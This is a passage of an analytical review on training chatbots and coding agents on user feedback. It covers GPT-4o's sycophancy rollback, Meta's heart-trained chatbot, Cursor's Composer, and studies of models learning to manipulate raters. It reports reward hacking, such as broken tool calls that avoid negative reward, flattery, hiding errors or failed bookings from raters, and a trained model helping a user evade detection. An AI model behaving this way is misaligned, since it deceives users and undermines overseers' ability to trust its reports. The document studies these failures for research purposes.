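Part of this contrast comes from how the classifier found the cases. It often identified users who had acted against their values by their expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. People who hold a false belief may not realise it and so have no reason to complain. The classifier also missed users who later regretted an action but never told Claude. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, it found signs of actions against the user's values in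 0.018% and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%.

The high approval shows that thumbs ratings are a poor warning of these risks, because approval should have been lower if users had noticed the problem and disliked it. But the association doesn't show that the risky answers caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated safer answers.

Suppose raters fall into two equal groups, and neither group's ratings depend on the answer. Raters in the first group want reassurance and click thumbs-up 90% of the time, and Claude gives them risky validation in half of their conversations. Raters in the second group click thumbs-up 70% of the time and get risky validation in 5% of their conversations. Conversations with risky validation would then have an 88% approval rate, compared with 80% overall, even though the validation didn't affect anyone's rating. Comparing conversations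 on the same topic would not rule this out, since both kinds of rater can ask about the same topic.

Selection could also contribute. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as especially helpful or problematic. The classifier also adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level difference can move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate" and so into the risky group.

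Whether training on thumbs ratings would make Claude riskier depends on how people would rate different answers to the same request. Sharma and colleagues compared answers this way, but used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers instead of user ratings. They generated 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of risky answers changed little as the sets grew, so the preference model did little to discourage them. A model trained directly on thumbs ratings might behave differently.

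One example also shows how hard it is to judge which answers are harmful. A user who was tired, hungry and behind on a report asked the assistant to decide what to do next. The preference model gave a higher score to an answer that firmly instructed the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes than to one that gave similar advice but left the choice to the user. The study classed the firm instructions as disempowering, although the user had asked for them and they may have been what the user needed.

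### Complaints caused by serving faults

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's postmortem, which Willison (2025) quotes, attributed the problems to infrastructure bugs alone and denied that the company lowers quality when demand is high. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31.
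- A misconfigured set of servers corrupted the output of three models, for between four days and a little over a week.
- A compiler bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause.

Unlike Ben's expired password, these faults changed the answers themselves. Users who complained about a corrupted answer were right that it was bad, but training the model to avoid such answers would not repair a server. If the corruption was obvious, training on the complaint might do little harm, since the model would rarely produce such text when working properly. A subtler fault could do more damage, because the log would pair an ordinary-looking answer with a bad rating, and the model might learn to avoid some harmless feature of the answer, such as its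 length or tone.

Serving faults can also distort comparisons between models. If a company had compared ratings of Sonnet 4 and another model on August 31, the routing error would have counted against Sonnet 4. Randomly assigning users to the two models would not have prevented this, because the fault would still have affected one model more than the other. The company would have needed to record which servers handled each request and exclude ratings of the affected requests.

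A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time caused by changes to products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes. One was a lower default amount of reasoning, which Anthropic introduced in March after some users reported that Claude thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Users then complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change in April. A separate bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The third change was an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of Claude's code.

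At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. The company says specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the causes. A count of thumbs-down ratings could have shown that satisfaction was falling, but not that a program was deleting the model's reasoning. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the earlier incident, Anthropic also thanked users for detailed reports.

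### Why the cause is usually missing

Often the user doesn't know the cause either. Someone whose request went to a misconfigured server saw only a strange answer, just as Ben at first saw only a crash. Users who do know the cause have little reason to explain it, since a thumbs-down takes one click and a useful bug report can take several minutes. The emoji reactions Meta collects also come without an explanation.

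A log may also link feedback to the wrong part of the conversation. Liu and colleagues assume that each comment refers to the latest answer, but acknowledge that a user may be asking for a change to an earlier one. In Sharma and colleagues' data, each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation. If a user clicked thumbs-up for a clear explanation near the beginning, the rating would also count in favour of any bad advice that came later.

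Other evidence never appears in the conversation. A server records its own errors, a code editor records whether a program ran, and the user may learn only weeks later that the advice was bad. Companies could link some of these records to ratings, but privacy rules and limited storage times restrict this. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time and could not follow users between them, so they would have missed a user returning a week later to say that sending the message had been a mistake.

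When a conversation log doesn't record why a user gave feedback, an AI system that reads the log can guess the reason, but a message such as "This doesn't work" could refer to a server fault or a bug in the code. Methods that estimate an answer's true quality from the few thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give must therefore rely on assumptions about the reasons for those ratings or on evidence from outside the conversation.

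## Company reports of training on user reactions

To find out what happens when it trains a model on users' reactions in past conversations, a company has to train the model and give it to users. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have done this and published some of the results. An A/B test can show that a new model changed users' reactions, but not which of its features caused the change. A company's incident report can reveal a failure that no test was designed to find, but its explanation of the cause is usually a judgment made afterwards.

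### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. The model told one user that their joking proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began returning users to an earlier version the next day.

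OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory. A week later, OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

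Other accounts put more of the blame on user feedback. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated the update concluded that it gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed. To measure how much, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with every other change but without the thumbs signal. None of these accounts describes such a comparison.

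The share of flattery due to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not be well defined. OpenAI notes that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 5 points, and that each of three changes adds 2 points for flattery. Flattery then has a net loss of 3 points with one change and 1 point with two, but a net gain of 1 point with all three, so training starts to favour it. Testing the changes one at a time would reveal no problem, and removing any one of them would have prevented the flattery.

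Some of the sycophancy also came before the April update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version, which the company had just restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the March version's behaviour. But in its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so the March version may have learned from them in some other way.

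Before releasing the update, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests of these, users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version validated users too readily, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the version because of the positive reactions.

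Users in the A/B test probably did like the new model. The test could not show that they liked it for a bad reason, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are close to what the new reward measured. Choosing the best of several candidate models by users' reactions also optimises for those reactions, so it would favour the most flattering candidate even if none had been trained on thumbs ratings.

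The public complaints don't contradict the test, because they came from unusually vocal users who could also compare their answers with other people's. Users who saw that everyone was getting the same compliment may have stopped finding it sincere.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The second change may help less than it appears to, since the April version had also done well on daily return rates among users. Users' reactions also kept pushing the company towards a warmer chatbot. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in a message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked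 to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Hearts and goodbyes in Meta's chatbot

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence about the effect of user feedback, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

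| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per message, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

(The last three rows come from fixed sets of test prompts, so the safety figures are not rates in ordinary use.)

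The main visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people had already been giving the most hearts.

The heart-trained versions also said goodbye too often. The researchers' data make it possible to follow this failure from the users' habits to the finished model:

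1. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, in response to a warm closing message. 
2. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.
3. The reward model learned to give high scores to farewells and to emotionally rich language. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.
4. Meta reserved one set of prompts for raising the heart score. On these, the chatbot learned from whichever of its four answers scored highest. A farewell among the four had an advantage, and each time one won, the chatbot became more likely to write another.
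5. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

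The farewell and the heart have the same cause, a satisfied user who is about to leave. The reward model had access to the earlier conversation, so it could in principle have learned that a farewell suits only a user who is leaving. But the log probably contained few farewells in the middle of conversations, so the reward model had little evidence of how users would react to them.

Hearts are also a poor signal of annoyance. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so an infuriating answer that never gets a heart scores just 0.1 percentage points below average. Training on hearts therefore barely penalizes a misplaced goodbye, while a well-placed one doubles the chance of a reward.

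Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, where the chatbot repeated its goodbyes. But the moderate version, which used a lower weight, still showed about 60% as large an increase in "bye" and the same loss of follow-up questions.

### What the extra hearts mean

The goodbyes themselves explain little of the 28% gain. If they still received hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by about 2%. The warmer tone may explain much of the rest. Some of the gain could also come from the researchers' choice to measure hearts per message.

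If one conversation in 100 gets a heart, always on its last message, and each conversation contains ten answers, the rate is one heart per 1,000 answers, or 0.1%. If the chatbot ends conversations after eight answers instead, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% gain, even though users have given no extra hearts. The researchers do not report hearts per user or conversation length, so it isn't clear how much this effect matters, but the drop in follow-up questions makes it a serious possibility.

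Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, shows that this is a general problem with live tests of chat models. A benchmark gives two models the same prompts. In an A/B test, users respond to each model's answers, so the models soon receive different prompts. If P₀ and P₁ are the prompts that users send to the old and new models, and Y₀ and Y₁ are the models' results, the difference measured in the test has two parts:

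E_P₁[Y₁] − E_P₀[Y₀] = ( E_P₀[Y₁] − E_P₀[Y₀] ) + ( E_P₁[Y₁] − E_P₀[Y₁] )

The first bracket compares the models on the old model's prompts. The second measures how much the new model's results change because users send it different prompts.

Li gives an example in which people ask for help with emails. The old model writes usable drafts for 90% of routine requests and 30% of difficult ones, while the new model does so for 90% and 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, and the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult ones. The old model now succeeds 83% of the time and the new one 72%. The new model would have succeeded 88% of the time on the old model's requests. Its better answers therefore raise the success rate by about 4 points, but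 the harder requests lower it by almost 16.

The goodbyes from Meta's model could have had the opposite effect. A chatbot can get a higher rate of hearts, without improving its answer to any particular prompt, by steering people towards the end of a conversation, where hearts are common. Li describes a similar form of reward hacking, in which a model steers users towards easier requests.

Comparing models on fixed prompts avoids this problem but misses changes in what people use the model for. A company could report both comparisons and the mix of requests each model received.

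The statistical test raises a further question. Meta randomised users, but Han and colleagues treated each prompt as an independent observation. Someone who gives hearts freely may supply many of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than their calculation suggests. If every user sends m prompts and one user's reactions have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance is larger by a factor of

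1 + (m − 1)ρ

The moderate version's 9.7% gain had a p-value of 0.034 before any correction. It would lose significance at the 5% level if this factor were above about 1.17, which would take a correlation of only 0.009 with 20 prompts per user. The aggressive version's 28% gain would remain significant up to a factor of about 9, or a correlation of 0.42, so the evidence for it is much stronger.

### What Meta gave up for the hearts

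Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline. When two answers' scores differ by that much, annotators should prefer the baseline's about 56% of the time, since σ(0.25) ≈ 0.56. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The loss is therefore modest, assuming the reward model predicts annotators' judgments well.

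Safety was also slightly worse in both heart-trained versions. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the heart score sometimes penalised correct refusals. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, and they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

They also recommend using the heart score to screen new models before release. Across ten earlier models, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. Even with only ten models, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is good evidence that the score can predict hearts for models of this kind.

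The correlation is weaker evidence about models trained to raise the score, because Meta had not trained any of the ten models that way. Such training tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. In the two heart-trained versions, the score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The version with the larger score gain also had the larger gain in hearts, but in both versions hearts rose less than the score. A high correlation also doesn't show that hearts are a good goal. If goodbyes raise both the score and the number of hearts, they strengthen the correlation.

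Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, even after controlling for how much they used the chatbot on the first day. But people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so this does not show that getting users to give more hearts would make more of them return. The researchers list retention as a signal for future work.

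A separate experiment tested whether a reward model can learn from ratings of single answers, without pairs of answers to the same prompt. The researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad according to the original comparison. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than one trained on the pairs. This is encouraging for training on user feedback, which comes as ratings of single answers. But the labels came from people who had compared two answers to the same prompt, so the experiment did not include the causes outside the answer that affect real users' ratings.

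### Meta's AI characters

Meta's work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger led to a more cautious use of reactions. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether users would click thumbs-up or continue chatting, and found four biases that made these predictors easy to exploit. The predictors favoured long answers over clarifying questions and relied too much on how satisfied the user had sounded in previous turns. They also favoured flattery and phrases such as "have a good night", which are common at the end of conversations, when users tend to give a thumbs-up. Finally, the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognising the use without judging the answer.

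Essentially the same bias towards endings led to the goodbyes in Meta's other chatbot. It appeared with a different reaction in a different product, which suggests that it isn't specific to heart reactions.

These biases help explain why the team used the predictors only to rank candidate answers for training. When the candidates answer the same prompt, any constant advantage from the type of use or the earlier conversation cancels out. A preference for long answers or warm farewells remains, but ranking limits the damage because the choice is among only a few answers.

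Nie and colleagues also give the failure of version 12 as a reason for this decision. They compared each new version with the previous one by having a reward model choose between the two versions' answers. It chose version 12's answers 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a seven-day A/B test, the company's measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9% and its measure of breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%).

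The researchers conclude that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. This explains the gap between the two sets of prompts well. But the main reward came from annotators, so version 12 illustrates the risk of optimising any learned reward too hard, and isn't direct evidence that thumbs or continued chatting caused the failure. In a small study, scores from the predictors of those reactions also generally rose from version 7 to version 12, so they don't seem to have clearly indicated the problem.

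After version 12, the team treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign and aimed for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement improved again. Such a limit is sensible, but its exact value is based on one failure among eight public releases.

The engagement measures are breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of the test period's intervals in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Users are randomly assigned a version, but the version can affect who becomes active, so comparing depth between versions may mean comparing different kinds of people.

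Suppose that 500 of 1,000 users chat with the old version and send 20 messages each. With a new version, those 500 still send 20 messages each, and another 50 users start chatting and send 5 each. Average depth then falls from 20 messages to 18.6, a drop of about 7%, though nobody is chatting less. This may not have happened with version 12, since its breadth hardly changed, but the mix of active users can change while breadth stays level.

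Most comparisons between versions also combined several changes. Version 9 introduced images on request, and version 10 let the chatbot add images on its own, so not all of their gains can be credited to better text. Some of Meta's other tests changed only one thing. In one, the team trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on older prompts. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This is strong evidence that fresh conversations helped on these measures, but it concerns the prompts, not users' reactions to the answers.

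Not every bad habit comes from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, but the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 steps of training. They attribute this to the chat model copying the style of earlier turns. Alternatively, the reward model may still have scored cheerful wording higher, and such wording often comes with emojis. Either way, correcting a reward for one visible feature may not stop that feature from becoming more common.

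A gain in engagement, even if measured perfectly, doesn't show that users are better off, because people may chat longer out of enjoyment, loneliness or difficulty stopping. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are struggling may use a chatbot more. Either way, the result shows that time spent chatting is a poor measure of how well users are doing. The fall in engagement with version 12 therefore doesn't establish that it was worse for its users.

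### Gaps in the reward for Cursor's coding agent

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. In 2026, Cursor described how it uses programmers' reactions to train new versions of Composer, sometimes several in a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two failures in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in which Composer avoided bad rewards without doing better work.

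The first involved tool calls, which are the agent's requests to read a file or run a command. If a call was invalid, Cursor discarded the example from training. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never led to a negative reward.

In a simple policy gradient, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call is discarded, so it effectively has a reward of zero and training favours it. This is an extreme case of selection into feedback, since the model's behaviour decided which examples counted. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

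The second failure involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became a worse choice than editing, even when the question was unnecessary. The share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

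A simpler reward from Cursor Tab, the company's feature for suggesting edits, shows how the value of doing nothing affects a model. In the illustration that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is reasonable for Tab, because programmers have not asked for the suggestion and a poor one distracts them. Composer's users have asked for work, so a reward of zero for avoiding that work is too high.

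Clarifying questions were too rare under Meta's thumbs-based predictors and too common under Cursor's reward. Neither reward measured whether a question was useful.

The choice of measure can also make a product look much better than it is. After training on programmers' reactions, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The higher rate came almost entirely from making fewer suggestions, since the number accepted rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers still benefited because they saw fewer suggestions they did not want.

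According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on acceptance rate could lead its coding assistant, Copilot, to favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimise for the amount of suggested code that programmers accept and keep, among other measures. This makes trivial suggestions less rewarding, but it could favour code that is longer than necessary.

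### Faster answers and fewer complaints

Cursor also A/B tested a new version of Composer 1.5. Agent edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The company didn't publish confidence intervals or the number of users, so it's hard to judge how precise these figures are.

If the differences are not due to chance, the new version caused them. But complaints may have fallen at least partly because users waited less, rather than because the answers were better. The laboratory experiments on waiting found effects in both directions and did not test coding agents, so we can't use them to estimate how many complaints a 10.3% shorter wait would prevent. Edits may also have lasted longer because Composer attempted fewer risky ones. Cursor says it had stabilised that behaviour, but the published test results do not include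 how often each version edited code.

Giving a third group of users the new version, with its responses delayed to match the old version's speed, could help separate these explanations. If this group complained as rarely as the other users of the new version, the drop in complaints would be due mainly to better answers. If it complained as often as users of the old version, speed would be the better explanation.

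Jackson and colleagues do not explain why Composer became faster. The shorter wait would be a benefit of the training if Composer had learned to solve tasks in fewer steps, but not if Cursor had simply put the new version on less busy servers.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in a live product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and will object, which makes each hack something like a bug report. This is plausible for code that visibly fails. It was less true of the broken tool calls, because the training system discarded the evidence, and user objections would not have protected OpenAI, whose test users liked the flattering model. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both of Cursor's own examples arose because it did not.

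Coding agents now work for longer without supervision. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished task instead of a single edit. This should make it easier to tell whether the work succeeded, but it will also obscure which of the agent's many steps led to the result and leave more time for something unrelated to go wrong.

Cursor has since released newer models, but their results do not isolate the effect of user feedback. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, attributes the model's improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. The company also worked on Composer's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task, qualities that it considers important to users and that existing benchmarks measure poorly.

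## Simulated training in which models learn to influence raters

Over a conversation, an assistant's answers can change the user's mood, their expectations, whether they believe the task succeeded, and whether they give a rating at all, though no answer can end a server outage or renew Ben's expired password. Because the model has some control over these outside causes of the rating, training can teach it to use them. Researchers have studied this mainly through mathematics and simulated users, partly because an experiment on real users could mean training a model to manipulate them.

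### Why training rewards influence

A model can also learn to influence whether users rate its answers. If, for example, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and asking for a rating doubles this share, a model that learns to ask only after its good answers will collect more thumbs-up without answering any better. Composer's broken tool calls had a similar effect because they kept likely failures out of the reward.

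Influence on the user's state of mind can also pay off later in the conversation. The total rating over several turns is

total = Σₜ R(xₜ, aₜ, θₜ),  where θₜ₊₁ = g(θₜ, aₜ, εₜ)

Here xₜ is the context at turn t, aₜ is the answer, θₜ is the user's state of mind, and εₜ is everything the model cannot affect, such as an outage. Each answer affects both the current rating and the state of mind in which the user rates everything that follows. Reinforcement learning over several turns gives the model credit for both effects, whether the user is happier because the problem is solved or because of flattery.

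*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses settings where an AI system can change the preferences, beliefs and emotions behind a user's ratings. In its main example, the system can show conspiracy theories to a user who at first dislikes them and rates them −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same content +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him this content for n turns earns a total of 100(n − 2), which is −100 for one turn, 0 for two and 800 for ten. A longer training horizon (the number of future turns that count) can therefore increase the total reward for changing the user, despite the low rating at the start.

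A one-turn horizon would protect Bob, but it would not remove every incentive to influence users. A compliment can lift a user's mood before they give feedback, so it can improve the rating within the same turn. Carroll and colleagues also show that shortening the horizon can create new incentives for influence while removing others.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would also protect him, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would help keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user would otherwise come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best option.

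A recommender's score can depend heavily on whether it is judged by users' preferences before or after it has influenced them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports a simulation in which an ordinary recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences users had after its recommendations had shifted them, but −0.08 by their initial preferences. A recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 by users' later preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones. A company that collected ratings only at the end would have preferred the ordinary recommender.

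### Long-term influence from short-sighted training

A model trained only on immediate ratings can still learn to influence people over the long term if another part of the development process optimizes for later results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future data. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, making its users more predictable, or driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

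The researchers' simplest test of reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns one point more in the next. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round, so the learner should have defected. Cooperation would mean it had learned to give up points now to improve its own future circumstances, which in this test stands for influencing users.

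Ordinary policy-gradient learners defected as intended. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Large groups trained this way often cooperated, although each learner's reward still covered only one round. Learners that had cooperated were in better circumstances when the selection happened, so their behavior spread.

If a company trains several versions of a model on immediate ratings but releases the one whose users return most often, its choice can favour long-term influence that the training did not account for. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it selected a GPT-4o version partly on daily return rates.

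Even without this selection, another common algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed the test. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs the researchers show. Its own past behaviour confounded its learning. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate after having cooperated in the previous round, and it attributed the benefit of the earlier move to the current one.

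Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner's investment benefits the next learner rather than itself. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, selection between learners increased the shift in users only when the recommenders were more than about 60% accurate. A weak model's good behaviour may therefore be poor evidence of what a stronger model would learn from the same training.

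### Raters who see only part of what happened

A user's beliefs are easiest to influence when the user cannot check them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of an AI agent's work. In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install a second program, CUDA. The attempt succeeds half the time, and the agent cannot change those odds, but it can add an instruction that hides any error message, so that a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log.

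A rater who finds nothing about CUDA in the log does not know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely and considers a hidden failure one point worse than an open one.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
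| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent did not try | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The estimate of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. An agent that reports errors has a true average value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater's estimate is the same. An agent that hides them has a true average value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but the rater's estimate is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training on the rater's judgments therefore teaches the agent to hide errors.

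In general, if a model loses r points for hiding a failure, training favours hiding it whenever the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure before training stopped favouring hiding.

Making the rater more suspicious does not always improve training. If the installation had only a 10% chance of success, the agent should not try, since stopping is worth 1 and an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater who is 90% sure that an empty log means hidden errors would value that log at −4.4. Training would then teach the agent to make the attempt openly, just to show the rater that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if a rater's limited view leads training to a policy that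 is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of the two. The proof assumes unlimited comparison data, so collecting more ratings would not solve the problem.

They also tested a correction that makes the learning algorithm account for what the rater can see and what the rater believes. With it, the algorithm found the best policy in three of four cases but failed in the 50% example above. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the ratings are consistent with the rater valuing a success far more highly when errors are switched off. The correction also requires knowing what each rater believes, which a company can at best estimate.

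The failed installation is bad luck, like Ben's expired password. If the agent always reported it, the failure would only add noise to the ratings. But when the agent can choose whether the rater finds out, the failure gives it a reason to deceive the rater.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would discover strategies for influencing raters on its own. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and created four kinds of conversation with about 128,000 starting situations.

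| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
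| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their political views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training repeated the following steps:

1. The model talked to simulated users.
2. A second language model, which had a description of the user, predicted how that user would rate each answer from 1 to 10. This was usually another copy of Llama, but GPT-4o-mini for the advice conversations.
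3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, the method that Liu and colleagues also used, and started again with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. One user in the therapy environment, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of stealing medication to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised on how to avoid detection. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

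The kind of influence differed between environments. In the therapy and politics conversations, the model mostly learned to give users the approval they already wanted, without needing to change their state of mind. In the advice conversations, its answer affected what users did next. Users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, so the model learned to make that action more likely. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it is the clearest case here of a model changing a user's later circumstances to improve its ratings.

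Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns. Training became unstable, and harm was not significantly greater than with one or two turns. Their experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the theory that longer horizons strengthen the incentive to influence raters.

### The booking that always fails

In the booking environment, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket and provides the details. The assistant calls the booking tool, which always returns an error that only the assistant can see.

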